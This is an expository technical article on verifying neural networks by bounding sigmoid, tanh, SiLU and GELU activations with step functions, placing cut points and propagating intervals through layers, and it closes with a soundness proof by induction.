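# Bounding neural network activations with step functions: construction, interval propagation and soundness

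## What step bounds are and what they are used to prove

Step bounds are two staircase-shaped functions, one that never dips below a curve and one that never rises above it. They are used in neural network verification, the part of computer science that tries to prove statements about everything a trained network can output. The curve is a neuron's activation function, usually the sigmoid or the hyperbolic tangent. Both contain exponentials, which many automatic proof tools handle slowly or not at all, whereas a staircase consists of constants and comparisons. Replacing the curve with its two staircases loses precision, but it lets a computer calculate, in finite time, a range that contains every possible output.

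### The network and its activations

A feedforward network computes its output layer by layer. In the standard layout, as Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, describe it, every neuron passes its value to every neuron of the next layer, and no connections run between neurons of the same layer. A neuron with incoming values a₁, …, aₙ first forms a weighted sum and adds a constant, the bias:

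z = w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The number z is the pre-activation. The neuron applies a fixed one-variable function, the activation, to z and outputs the result. Training sets the weights and biases, so they are known constants during verification. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) draws the weighted sum and the activation as separate nodes of a graph. This separation is useful because simple arithmetic gives the interval for the weighted sum, and only the activation needs step bounds.

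The sigmoid has the formula

σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

and the shape of a flattened S. It starts close to 0 on the far left, climbs through exactly 1/2 at x = 0, where its slope reaches a maximum of 1/4, and levels off just under 1 on the far right. It never reaches 0 or 1. The hyperbolic tangent,

tanh(x) = (e^x − e^(−x))/(e^x + e^(−x)),

is the same S on a different scale. It runs from −1 to 1, passes through 0 at x = 0 and has slope 1 there. Since tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1, any bound on one curve converts into a bound on the other. Both functions are strictly increasing, meaning that a larger input always gives a larger output, and step bounds rely on that property throughout. The rectified linear unit or ReLU, max(0, x), which is very common in modern networks, consists of two straight pieces. Linear arithmetic describes it exactly, so it has much less need of a staircase.

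### The verification question

Verification means checking whether every input from a given set leads to an output that satisfies a given condition. Leofante and colleagues write this as a formula: for all x and y, if pre(x) holds and y is the network's output on x, then post(y) holds. The precondition pre defines the set of inputs, and the postcondition post is the condition on their outputs. Grundt, Jurj and colleagues (2022), in *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT*, negate the same formula and have a solver search for an input that satisfies the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the original formula holds.

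The most studied property is robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. Albarghouthi illustrates it with a greyscale image c of a handwritten 7. The image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The precondition admits any image x in which every pixel is within 0.1 of the corresponding pixel in c. The postcondition requires the network to give x the same label as c. A single admissible image with a different label would be a counterexample.

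The admissible images form a box, which is a set defined by one interval for each variable, with no constraints between variables. For pixel i the interval is [cᵢ − 0.1, cᵢ + 0.1]. Each pixel can vary independently, so the box contains uniformly brighter and darker copies of the 7, as well as every image in which some pixels brighten and their neighbours darken within these intervals.

Running the network on images from the box and checking their labels cannot cover the whole box. With real-valued pixels, the box holds infinitely many images. Storing each pixel in 8 bits makes the number finite, but there are still too many images to test. A tolerance of 0.1 allows each pixel at least 26 of the 256 brightness levels, so a box of 784-pixel images holds at least 26^784 images, which is more than 10^1,100.

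Sampling a portion of the box leaves gaps, and a network can misbehave inside a gap. Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 1, two sigmoid neurons, and the output

σ(10000(x − 0.5045)) − σ(10000(x − 0.5055)).

Testing the 101 inputs 0, 0.01, 0.02, …, 1 gives an output below 10^(−19) every time, but at x = 0.505, midway between two of the tested inputs, the output is about 0.987. A finer grid would reveal this high output but miss one in another network with larger weights. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of verification methods, likewise warns that techniques that replace a continuous set of inputs with a discrete one risk missing a violation. Finite tests amount to a proof only when combined with a proven limit on how much the output can change between them.

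Cleverer sampling has the same problem. SobolBox, an entrant in this year's international verification competition, spreads points evenly through the input box, then runs optimisers from the most promising ones to search for the largest and smallest outputs. It reports that a property holds if the range it has found contains no violation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a tool description in which SobolBox's developer rates these answers as high-confidence but unsound, since a sampled range can be too narrow but never too wide. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, which suggests how seriously the field takes the difference between high-confidence and sound answers.

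### Four rectangles around the sigmoid

Step bounds err in the opposite direction, towards a range that is too wide. Albarghouthi introduces them with cut points at −1, 0 and 1, the inputs where the staircases jump. The heights of the S-curve at these inputs are σ(−1) ≈ 0.269, σ(0) = 0.5 and σ(1) ≈ 0.731. The book uses 0.26 and 0.73, which are accurate enough for a drawing but not for a proof. The cut points divide the horizontal axis into four pieces, and one rectangle stands over each piece.

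| Piece | Lower step bound | Upper step bound | Step height |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ −1 | 0 | σ(−1) | about 0.269 |
| −1 < x ≤ 0 | σ(−1) | 0.5 | about 0.231 |
| 0 < x ≤ 1 | 0.5 | σ(1) | about 0.231 |
| x > 1 | σ(1) | 1 | about 0.269 |

The two middle rectangles have width 1. The curve crosses each of them from the bottom left corner to the top right, where the next rectangle begins. The outer two extend infinitely, one to the left and one to the right. The four top edges form the upper staircase, and the four bottom edges form the lower one.

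The rectangles contain the whole curve. Because σ is increasing, σ(x) lies between σ(0) and σ(1) for any x between 0 and 1, and these two values are the bottom and top of the rectangle over that piece. The same argument covers the piece from −1 to 0. On each outer piece, the value of σ at the cut point gives one horizontal edge of the rectangle, and the other edge is at 0 or 1 because σ stays between 0 and 1 everywhere.

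The rectangles discard the shape of the curve inside each piece. Inputs of 0.01 and 0.99 produce different sigmoid values, about 0.502 and 0.729, but have the same bounds, 0.5 and σ(1). More cut points make the rectangles smaller. Grundt and colleagues, for instance, tried boxes of width 0.5 from −8 to 8, with one unbounded box at each end.

### What the bounds can prove, and what they cannot

Once every activation in a network has step bounds, interval propagation from the input box X to the output layer gives an enclosure E, a set that contains every output the network can produce on inputs in X. If F(X) is the true set of outputs on X, then F(X) ⊆ E. If a check then shows that E ⊆ S, where S is the set of outputs that satisfy the postcondition, it follows that F(X) ⊆ S, so the property holds for every input in the box.

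If E is not contained in S, we usually can't conclude whether all the real outputs lie in S. The part of E outside S may contain real outputs or only values that the approximation added. For example, a network with a single sigmoid neuron, weight 1 and bias 0, has true outputs from about 0.550 to 0.690 when its input ranges over [0.2, 0.8]. The four rectangles give the enclosure [0.5, σ(1)], which ends at about 0.731.

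The enclosure proves that every output is below 0.75. It cannot prove that every output is below 0.7, although this is true, because the enclosure extends past 0.7. The bounds allow a value such as 0.72, which violates the claim, but no input in [0.2, 0.8] produces it. Such a violation is called a spurious counterexample. The claim that every output is below 0.68 is false, because an input of 0.8 gives 0.690. The check fails here too, since the enclosure also extends past 0.68. A failed check therefore does not show whether a property is true or false.

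The one exception is when the enclosure and the permitted outputs have no point in common. Every input in the box then violates the property, so the enclosure above does refute the claim that all outputs are below 0.4. This rarely helps in practice, because a violation typically affects only a few inputs in the box. Refuting a property normally requires running the real network on a concrete input. Ladner and colleagues explain that under the competition rules, when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that the organisers can run themselves. Tools built on step bounds can respond to a spurious counterexample by narrowing the pieces and trying again.

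A method is sound if its bounds include every value that can occur, so any property proved of the bounds holds for the network. It is complete if it can prove every true property. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* says that a sound verifier misses no violation but may raise false alarms, while a complete one raises no false alarms but may miss violations. In Albarghouthi's treatment of constraint solving, completeness means that every solution of the constraints corresponds to something the network really does, so any counterexample is genuine.

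Step bounds with finitely many cut points are sound but incomplete, and how much they prove depends on how tight they are. Bounding every sigmoid output by [0, 1], for example, is sound but proves almost nothing. Completeness is not enough on its own either, since a method that declared every property true would be complete but useless. Exact verification is both sound and complete, but it is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast on all cases. According to the survey, most recent tools for large networks keep soundness and give up completeness.

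### Where the method comes from

Interval arithmetic, which calculates with a lower and an upper limit instead of a single number, is older than computer science. Scientists used it to track how measurement errors accumulate. In 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation, a general theory of analysing a program by running it on simplified descriptions of sets of values. Zakrzewski examined the accuracy of neural networks analytically in 2001, but a survey by Leofante and colleagues, including Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella, credits those two with the first automated verification, in 2010. Albarghouthi, who did not co-write the survey, also knows of no earlier encoding of networks as constraints for verification. Pulina and Tacchella enclosed the sigmoid in interval boxes of fixed width and passed the result to a solver called HySAT. They tested this on a network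 with three hidden neurons, trained on 141 examples, that predicts the position of a robot arm's working end from six joint angles. A later essay, *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”*, contrasts this with a beginners' tutorial on handwritten digits that trains on 60,000 examples. The early methods could handle some tens of activations.

Verification reached much larger networks in 2017, when Huang and others worked on one with about 1.25 million parameters. In 2018, groups around Gehr, Gowal and Wang published analyses based on intervals. Albarghouthi dates the arrival of interval arithmetic in the field to those papers, but *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* puts it in 2017, as an aid to constraint solvers. In a 2021 textbook, Albarghouthi set out the step encoding for any increasing or decreasing activation, crediting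 a 2017 paper by Ehlers, and treated intervals separately.

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. The benchmarks included several networks with sigmoids and, at the upper end, a ReLU network with 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, bounds activations with sloped lines rather than steps, though at least one entrant still uses plain interval propagation. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

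## Building step bounds for a single activation

To build step bounds for an increasing activation f, choose cut points c₁ < c₂ < … < cₙ and compute f at each of them. The cut points divide the number line into n + 1 pieces. On a piece between two neighbouring cut points, the lower step is the value of f at the left end and the upper step is its value at the right end. The two outer pieces have only one end each, so the missing bound comes from the range of f. With L and U as the limits of that range (0 and 1 for the sigmoid), the bounds are:

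- L ≤ f(x) ≤ f(c₁) when x ≤ c₁
- f(cᵢ) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(cᵢ₊₁) when cᵢ ≤ x ≤ cᵢ₊₁
- f(cₙ) ≤ f(x) ≤ U when x ≥ cₙ

Each computed value is the upper step of the piece on its left and the lower step of the piece on its right, so n + 1 pieces take only n evaluations of the activation.

### Why the bounds hold

The argument for the four rectangles carries over to any choice of cut points, because it only needs f to be increasing with values between L and U. Since f is increasing, f(x) lies between f(cᵢ) and f(cᵢ₊₁) on each bounded piece. On the left outer piece, f(x) ≤ f(c₁) because f is increasing, and f(x) ≥ L because L is a lower bound for f. The right outer piece works the same way. Every real number lies in at least one piece, so the bounds cover every input.

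*Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function* (Bryant, Woodcock and Foster, 2025) proves both facts for the sigmoid in Isabelle/HOL, a program that accepts a proof only if it can verify every step.

The argument does not require f to be continuous, so it also covers activations with jumps. For a decreasing activation, the left end of each piece gives the upper bound and the right end gives the lower bound. If f has no upper limit, as with ReLU, the right outer piece has no upper step, and Albarghouthi drops the corresponding constraint.

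The proof assumes exact values of f, but a program computes rounded ones. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) lists 57 properties that activation code should have, including monotonicity, and only 44 hold. The program therefore needs to round stored lower steps down and upper steps up.

A table for the sigmoid σ converts into one for tanh through the identity tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1. The conversion halves every cut point and replaces every bound v with 2v − 1. This is valid because if σ stays between v₁ and v₂ on [a, b] and x lies in [a/2, b/2], then 2x lies in [a, b], so tanh(x) lies between 2v₁ − 1 and 2v₂ − 1.

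For tanh, the sigmoid's cut points of −1, 0 and 1 become −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the tallest step grows from 0.269 to 0.538. Leaving the cut points at −1, 0 and 1 would give sound but looser bounds, with a tallest step of 0.762, because tanh climbs faster than the sigmoid.

### What happens at a cut point

Two pieces meet at a cut point, so we need to specify which piece's constraint applies there. From here on, pieces are closed (they include their endpoints), so both constraints apply at a shared cut point.

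This is sound because the proof works for each closed piece separately. The value f(c) satisfies the constraint of the piece on the left of c and also that of the piece on the right, so imposing both cannot exclude it. It also makes the bounds exact at every cut point. With sigmoid cuts at −1, 0 and 1, the input 0 lies in [−1, 0], where the output is at most 0.5, and in [0, 1], where it is at least 0.5. Only 0.5 remains. (The stored bounds must have outward rounding for this to be safe. If both pieces store the same slightly wrong number for σ(c), the true value satisfies neither or only one of the constraints.)

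Published encodings often use half-open pieces instead, which include one end and leave out the other. Grundt and colleagues include the left end, so their piece from −8 to −7.5 contains −8 but not −7.5. Albarghouthi includes the right end. Either choice is sound for the sigmoid, but the bounds at a cut point are then a full step apart instead of exact.

A more serious loss comes from the strict inequalities that tend to accompany half-open pieces. Albarghouthi's general formula, which he offers for any monotonic activation, reads

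cᵢ < x ≤ cᵢ₊₁ implies f(cᵢ) < y ≤ f(cᵢ₊₁),

where y is the neuron's output. This is correct only if f is strictly increasing. ReLU equals 0 at both −2 and −1, so with those cut points the formula demands 0 < y ≤ 0, which no number satisfies. A solver would conclude that the pre-activation can never fall between −2 and −1, and would then "prove" any property at all for inputs that send it there. The sigmoid has no flat stretches in exact arithmetic, but in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic σ(38) and σ(40) both come out as exactly 1, and the same contradiction appears. With closed pieces and non-strict inequalities, a flat stretch just gives a step of height zero.

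Half-open definitions also make it easy to make mistakes at the boundary, and two such mistakes have been published. *Extending Neural Network Verification* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) treats the unit step activation, which takes a low value below a threshold and a high value at the threshold and above. Its exact method splits the inputs correctly, but its approximate method assigns only the low value to any pre-activation range within (−∞, threshold]. A range that ends exactly at the threshold can also produce the high value, which the computed set omits. The construction above avoids this error because the upper step on a closed piece is the value of f at the right end, which here is the high value.

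The other slip is in *Incremental Verification of Fixed-Point Implementations of Neural Networks* (2020), which replaces the sigmoid with a lookup table. The table has 4,000 entries spaced 0.01 apart from −20 to 20, and the output is 0 below that range and 1 above it. To speed up verification, the paper adds an assumption to each branch of the lookup. The branch for indices of 4,000 and above assumes that the index is at least 4,001. Verifiers discard any execution that breaks an assumption, so the check silently skips an input of exactly 20. This gap is tiny, but it makes the check unsound because a sound method has to cover every input.

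### How tall the steps are

Step height measures how much precision the bounds lose on a piece. By the mean value theorem, the rise of a smooth function between a and b equals (b − a) times its slope at some point between them. The height of a step is therefore at most the width of the piece times the steepest slope on it.

The sigmoid's slope has a convenient formula, σ′(x) = σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), which Bryant and colleagues also verified in Isabelle. Writing s for σ(x), the slope is s(1 − s) = 1/4 − (s − 1/2)², which explains why it peaks at 1/4 where x = 0. For tanh the slope is 1 − tanh²(x), which is at most 1. On a piece of width p, then:

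- the sigmoid's step height is at most p/4
- tanh's step height is at most p

The sigmoid bound goes back to *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, where Pulina and Tacchella use it to construct the steps. They evaluate σ at the left end of a piece of width p and add p/4 to get the upper step. Using the value of σ at the right end instead gives a tighter bound and requires no extra evaluation, since the next piece needs that value anyway. For the piece from 1 to 1.5, the actual rise is 0.087, while p/4 is 0.125.

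For narrow pieces near zero, the slope bound p/4 is close to the actual step height. The tallest step of width p is centred on 0 and has height σ(p/2) − σ(−p/2) = tanh(p/4). With p = 0.5 this is 0.1244, against 0.125 from the slope bound. A piece of the same width that starts at 0 has a slightly shorter step, at 0.1225. The slope bound is looser for wide pieces. At p = 4 it allows a height of 1, but no sigmoid step of that width is taller than 0.762.

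Away from zero, p/4 is much too large because the curve flattens. To the right of zero, the curve is steepest at the left end of each piece, so using the slope there instead of 1/4 gives a better estimate. On the piece from 3.5 to 4, this estimate is 0.0142, and the true height is 0.0113.

The outer pieces have infinite width, so the slope bound is useless for them. Their heights are σ(c₁) on the left and 1 − σ(cₙ) on the right. Bryant and colleagues use the inequality 1 − σ(x) < e^(−x) to place the last cut point. Setting cₙ = ln(1/ε) is enough to keep the right outer step below ε, which gives cₙ ≈ 4.61 for ε = 0.01.

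### Where to put the cut points

The simplest placement spaces the cut points equally along the input axis. Grundt and colleagues spaced them 0.5 apart from −8 to 8, which gives 33 cut points and 34 pieces, including the two outer ones. The largest step is σ(0.5) − σ(0) ≈ 0.1225.

Eighteen of these 34 pieces add little, because they lie beyond ±4, where the sigmoid changes by only 0.018 on each side. The eight pieces between −2 and 2 cover 76% of the total rise. Pulina and Tacchella used fewer pieces by starting the outer ones where the sigmoid comes within p/4 of its limits, at about ±1.95 when p = 0.5. This gives ten pieces in all and a largest step of 0.125, almost the same as with 34.

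We can do better by spacing the cut points equally along the output axis. For N pieces, place a cut point wherever the sigmoid passes through 1/N, 2/N, and so on up to (N − 1)/N. Solving σ(c) = t for c gives

c = ln(t/(1 − t)), with t = i/N for i = 1, …, N − 1.

Every step then has height 1/N, including the outer two. With N = 4, the cut points are −1.099, 0 and 1.099, and all four steps have height 0.25. The cut points −1, 0 and 1 came close to this by luck, with a largest step of 0.269. With more pieces the two placements drift apart:

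| | Equal input spacing | Equal output spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pieces | 34 | 34 |
| Outermost cut points | ±8 | about ±3.50 |
| Narrowest bounded piece | 0.5 | about 0.118 |
| Widest bounded piece | 0.5 | about 0.724 |
| Height of the outer steps | about 0.0003 | about 0.0294 |
| Largest step height | about 0.1225 | about 0.0294 |

For the same number of pieces, equal output spacing makes the largest step about four times smaller than equal input spacing does. Nine pieces with equal output spacing have a largest step of 0.111, which is smaller than the largest step with 34 pieces and equal input spacing. Equal input spacing from −8 to 8 would need about 138 pieces to reduce the largest step to 0.0294.

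No placement of N pieces has a largest step below 1/N. To prove this, add up the heights of all the steps:

σ(c₁) − 0, then σ(c₂) − σ(c₁), and so on, up to 1 − σ(c_(N−1)).

Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel and the step heights sum to 1. N numbers that sum to 1 can't all be smaller than 1/N, so at least one step has height 1/N or more. The largest step is exactly 1/N only if every step is 1/N, so equal output spacing is the only placement that minimizes the largest step.

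Choosing different step values would not reduce the gap either. On each piece, any sound pair of constants must enclose every value σ takes, so the gap between them is at least the difference between σ's values at the two ends. For tanh these differences add up to 2, so the smallest possible maximum gap over N pieces is 2/N, reached by halving the sigmoid's cut points.

The drawback of equal output spacing is that a program must search the list of cut points to find the right piece, which takes up to six comparisons for 33 cut points. With equal input spacing, simple arithmetic is enough. To use the 4,000-entry table in *Incremental Verification of Fixed-Point Implementations of Neural Networks*, a program multiplies the input by 100, adds 2,000 and reads off the entry. However, equal output spacing needs fewer pieces. About 400 would match the largest rise between neighbouring entries in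 that table, 0.0025.

Minimizing the largest step is also not always the right goal. Equal output spacing gives tighter bounds near zero, but equally wide pieces have smaller steps beyond ±2.5, and the difference is large far from zero. If a neuron's pre-activation stays between 5 and 7 for every input in the box, equal output spacing puts the whole interval in the outer piece and gives bounds of 0.971 and 1. Equally wide pieces give 0.9933 and 0.9991.

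If interval propagation has established that a neuron's pre-activation lies in [l, u], a cut point outside that interval never separates two inputs that can occur, so all the cut points should lie within it. The best placement on [l, u] has one cut point at l, one at u, and the others spaced so that the sigmoid rises by equal amounts between neighboring cut points. This follows from the same summation argument, with σ(u) − σ(l) in place of 1.

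The sigmoid rises by only 0.101 between pre-activations of 2 and 4. Dividing that interval into 32 pieces gives steps of height 0.0032, about one ninth the height of those in the 34-piece table for the whole axis. The two outer pieces, which cover inputs below 2 and above 4, should stay in the table so that it remains sound if it is reused for a wider range.

Methods that approximate activations with curves localise in the same way. In *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022) compute bounds l and u for each neuron's input, then fit a quadratic curve to the activation only on [l, u]. Localising step bounds requires a separate set of cut points for every neuron, and a new set whenever the input box changes, so a single shared table is easier to store and check.

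Refining a table by reducing p gives bounds inside the earlier ones if the new cut points include all the old ones, as when p is halved. Pulina and Tacchella state that this holds for every smaller p, but it can fail in their own tool, which starts with p = 0.5 and divides p by 1.1 after each spurious counterexample. This division moves nearly all the cut points, so the new bounds can be looser than the old ones in places.

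At x = 0.48, the piece with p = 0.5 starts at 0 and has an upper step of 0.625. After one refinement, the piece containing 0.48 starts at 0.4545 and has an upper step of 0.725. Both tables are sound, and the refinement reduces the largest step height, but the upper bound at this input is looser, so the new table may no longer rule out a violation that the old one did. Keeping the old cut points and adding new ones between them prevents this.

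### Activations that are not monotone

SiLU and GELU, two smooth alternatives to ReLU, fall and then rise as their input increases. SiLU multiplies its input x by the sigmoid σ(x). GELU multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x, which equals ½(1 + erf(x/√2)), where erf is the error function.

*Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) explains that SiLU must have a lowest point because it is negative for every x < 0, approaches 0 as x → −∞, and grows without limit as x → ∞. *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity* (2021) places the minimum at x = −1.2785, and the value there is about −0.2785. GELU's minimum is about −0.170, near x = −0.752.

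For these activations, the value at the left end of a piece is not always the lowest. We therefore evaluate the activation f at both ends of the piece and at every turning point inside it, where f changes from falling to rising or the reverse. The smallest of these values is the lower step and the largest is the upper step. Between two neighbouring points, f only rises or only falls, so f(x) lies between its values at those points, and the earlier proof applies to each stretch.

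Missing a turning point makes the bounds unsound. For example, SiLU is −0.2384 at x = −2 and −0.2689 at x = −1. Bounds computed from these two values alone would imply that the output never falls below −0.2689 on this piece, but it reaches −0.2785 at x = −1.2785. The error can be larger on wider pieces. On the piece from −4 to 0, the endpoints give a lower step of −0.072, but the true minimum is still −0.2785.

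A reliable list therefore needs a proof that it is complete, and a numerical search that happens to find one turning point doesn't provide it. For SiLU the proof is short. Its slope is

σ(x)·(1 + x(1 − σ(x))).

The first factor is always positive, so the slope has the sign of the second. For x ≥ 0, the second factor is at least 1. For x < 0, the term x(1 − σ(x)) equals x/(1 + e^x), which rises steadily from −∞ towards 0 as x increases, so it passes through −1 exactly once. SiLU therefore has exactly one turning point.

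According to *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026), the slope of GELU falls until x = −√2, rises until x = √2, and then falls again. The slope approaches 0 as x goes to −∞, so it is negative at −√2. It then rises to about 1.129 at √2, crossing zero once, and afterwards falls towards 1. GELU therefore also has a single turning point.

The same paper bounds this slope on an interval by evaluating it at both ends and at whichever of −√2 and √2 lie inside. This applies the turning-point rule to the slope instead of the activation. GELU's slope lies between −0.129 and 1.129, so the step height on a piece of width p is at most 1.13p. For SiLU, *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives slope limits of about −0.1 and 1.1, so the step height is at most about 1.1p.

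*Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity* turns the rule into a general routine for functions that fall to a minimum, rise to a maximum and then fall again, where any of these stretches may be absent. The sigmoid, tanh, ReLU, SiLU and GELU all have this shape. The routine needs only the locations of the minimum and maximum, and it also works for the functions' derivatives.

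Another option is to make the turning point a cut point, so that f is monotone on every piece. However, SiLU's turning point has no exact finite decimal form, and the value of SiLU at a nearby point is slightly above the true minimum. The lower steps on both sides should therefore use a number just below the minimum, such as −0.2785. Rounding to −0.278 would make the bound unsound, because −0.278 is above the minimum.

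If the first cut point c₁ lies to the left of SiLU's minimum, SiLU decreases across the whole left outer piece, so its bounds there are SiLU(c₁) and 0. If c₁ = −1, the minimum is inside the outer piece, and the lower step has to be −0.2785 instead of SiLU(−1) ≈ −0.2689. On the right, SiLU and GELU have no upper limit, so the last piece has a lower step but no upper one. Bounding the output from above then requires a proven upper limit on the pre-activation, which can serve as the last cut point.

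## Passing intervals through the layers, and why the result is sound

Interval propagation computes the proven limits on each pre-activation, working forward from the input box one layer at a time. In each layer, it uses the intervals of the incoming values to compute an interval for every weighted sum, and then uses that interval to compute one for the neuron's output. The output intervals form the input box for the next layer.

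### The interval of a weighted sum

Take a neuron with pre-activation z = w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ + b, where each incoming value aⱼ lies in [lⱼ, uⱼ]. If wⱼ is positive, z grows with aⱼ, so the smallest z needs aⱼ = lⱼ. If wⱼ is negative, z shrinks as aⱼ grows, and the smallest z needs aⱼ = uⱼ. This gives the rule in the form that Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2018), in *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks*, use:

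- lower end of z: add wⱼlⱼ for every wⱼ ≥ 0, wⱼuⱼ for every wⱼ < 0, and the bias b
- upper end of z: add wⱼuⱼ for every wⱼ ≥ 0, wⱼlⱼ for every wⱼ < 0, and the bias b

For z = 3a₁ − 2a₂ + 1 with a₁ in [1, 4] and a₂ in [0, 1], the lower end is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 and the upper end is 12 − 0 + 1 = 13. Forgetting the sign test and using both lower ends, then both upper ends, gives [4, 11]. This interval looks valid but is unsound, because a₁ = a₂ = 1 gives z = 2. The same mistake with a₁ in [1, 2] and a₂ in [0, 4] gives [4, −1], which a program can detect because the ends are in the wrong order.

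Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each interval by its centre and radius instead. If l and u are the vectors of lower and upper ends, then c = (l + u)/2 and r = (u − l)/2. For a whole layer with weight matrix W and bias vector b, the pre-activations have

- centre Wc + b
- radius |W|r

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. No sign test remains. The two forms agree because wⱼlⱼ = wⱼcⱼ − wⱼrⱼ for a positive weight and wⱼuⱼ = wⱼcⱼ + wⱼrⱼ for a negative one, and both right-hand sides equal wⱼcⱼ − |wⱼ|rⱼ. In the example, c = (2.5, 0.5) and r = (1.5, 0.5), so the centre is 7.5, the radius is 5.5, and the interval is again [2, 13].

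This interval is the exact range of z over the box. No value of z can fall outside it, because each term wⱼaⱼ lies between its own smallest and largest values. The lower end occurs at the corner where aⱼ = lⱼ for the non-negative weights and aⱼ = uⱼ for the negative ones, and the upper end occurs at the opposite corner. The straight line between these corners stays inside the box, and z changes continuously along it, so z takes every value in between.

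Van Emden and Moa (2007), in *The Fundamental Theorems of Interval Analysis*, prove that exact interval evaluation gives the exact range of any expression in which each variable occurs only once. A weighted sum has this form. The weights can be uncertain too. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for regions of weight space, including boxes, in which every setting of the weights meets a performance requirement. When the weights range over a box, both factors of each product are intervals, and the product ranges from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints. Each weight and each incoming value still occurs only once, so the interval for a single neuron is still exact.

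Even if the bounds on each neuron are exact, the box may not be exact for the whole layer, because neurons that share an input usually can't all reach their extremes at the same time.

### Two rules for the activation

If the pre-activation lies in [l, u] and the activation f is increasing, the output lies in [f(l), f(u)]. If f is also continuous, as the sigmoid and tanh are, this interval is the exact range of f on [l, u], because f takes every value between f(l) and f(u).

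With step bounds, the lower step at l and the upper step at u bound an increasing activation on [l, u]. These two values are enough even when [l, u] spans many pieces, because neither staircase decreases from left to right, so the lower staircase has its minimum at l and the upper has its maximum at u. If l or u is a cut point, the bound there is exact.

The step rule is equivalent to endpoint evaluation on a wider interval, which runs from the nearest cut point at or below l to the nearest cut point at or above u. If there is no cut point on one side, the rule uses the corresponding limit of the range of f, L or U, as the bound. Each bound can be looser than the one from endpoint evaluation on [l, u] by up to one step height, but the two methods give the same bounds when l and u are both cut points.

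For an activation such as SiLU, the staircases go down as well as up, so the steps at l and u may not be the extreme ones. Taking the smallest lower step and the largest upper step over all pieces that [l, u] touches gives sound bounds.

### A small network, line by line

The following network shows the two rules side by side:

y = σ(2x − 1) − σ(x), with x in [0, 1].

The network has one input, two hidden sigmoid neurons, and an output neuron with weights 1 and −1 and no activation. The step bounds use the cut points −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, where the sigmoid is about 0.1192, 0.3775, 0.6225 and 0.8808.

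| Quantity | Endpoint evaluation | Step bounds |
|---|---|---|
| x | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| z₁ = 2x − 1 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| z₂ = x | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| a₁ = σ(z₁) | [0.2689, 0.7311] | [0.1192, 0.8808] |
| a₂ = σ(z₂) | [0.5, 0.7311] | [0.3775, 0.8808] |
| y = a₁ − a₂ | [−0.4621, 0.2311] | [−0.7616, 0.5033] |

The first three lines are the same in both columns because the choice of activation rule has no effect until the sigmoid. The bounds on z₁ are 2·0 − 1 = −1 and 2·1 − 1 = 1.

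For a₁, endpoint evaluation computes σ(−1) and σ(1). The step rule instead uses the lower step σ(−2), because −1 lies in the piece [−2, −0.5], and the upper step σ(2), because 1 lies in the piece [0.5, 2]. For a₂, the lower end 0 lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so the lower step is σ(−0.5). The upper end is again 1, so the upper step is still σ(2).

The output weight on a₂ is negative, so the last line subtracts the upper end of a₂ from the lower end of a₁, and the lower end of a₂ from the upper end of a₁. Endpoint evaluation gives σ(−1) − σ(1) ≈ −0.4621 and σ(1) − σ(0) ≈ 0.2311. The steps give σ(−2) − σ(2) ≈ −0.7616 and σ(2) − σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.5033. (The table rounds to the nearest fourth decimal, not outward.)

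The step enclosure has width 1.265, compared with 0.693 for endpoint evaluation. All of the difference comes from moving the ends of the pre-activation intervals out to cut points: −1 to −2, 0 to −0.5, and 1 to 2 in both neurons. The true range of y is about [−0.2311, 0], so y stays below 0.25, but only the endpoint enclosure is tight enough to prove it.

The enclosure depends heavily on where the cut points are placed. With just three, at −1, 0 and 1, every end of z₁ and z₂ is a cut point, and the steps reproduce the endpoint enclosure if the pieces are closed. With the half-open pieces in Albarghouthi's encoding, −1 belongs to the left outer piece, where the lower step is 0, and 0 belongs to the piece that starts at −1. The enclosure then widens to [−0.7311, 0.4621].

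### Why the output box misses nothing

The soundness proof is an induction over the layers. It rests on these assumptions:

- Every input that the claim covers lies in the input box B₀.
- Every rule encloses. Given intervals that contain the values entering an operation, the rule returns an interval that contains the result.
- The network and the bound computation both use exact real arithmetic.

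Let v₀ be any input from the set X in the claim, and let vₖ be layer k's output vector when the network is run on v₀. Let Bₖ be the box that interval propagation computes for layer k. We need to prove that vₖ lies in Bₖ for every layer k.

The input v₀ lies in B₀ by assumption. Now suppose vₖ₋₁ lies in Bₖ₋₁. Each pre-activation of layer k lies in its computed interval because the weighted-sum rule encloses, and each output then lies in its computed interval because the activation rule encloses. The output intervals make up Bₖ, so vₖ lies in Bₖ. By induction, this is true up to the output layer. Since v₀ was an arbitrary input from X, the final box contains every output the network can produce on X.

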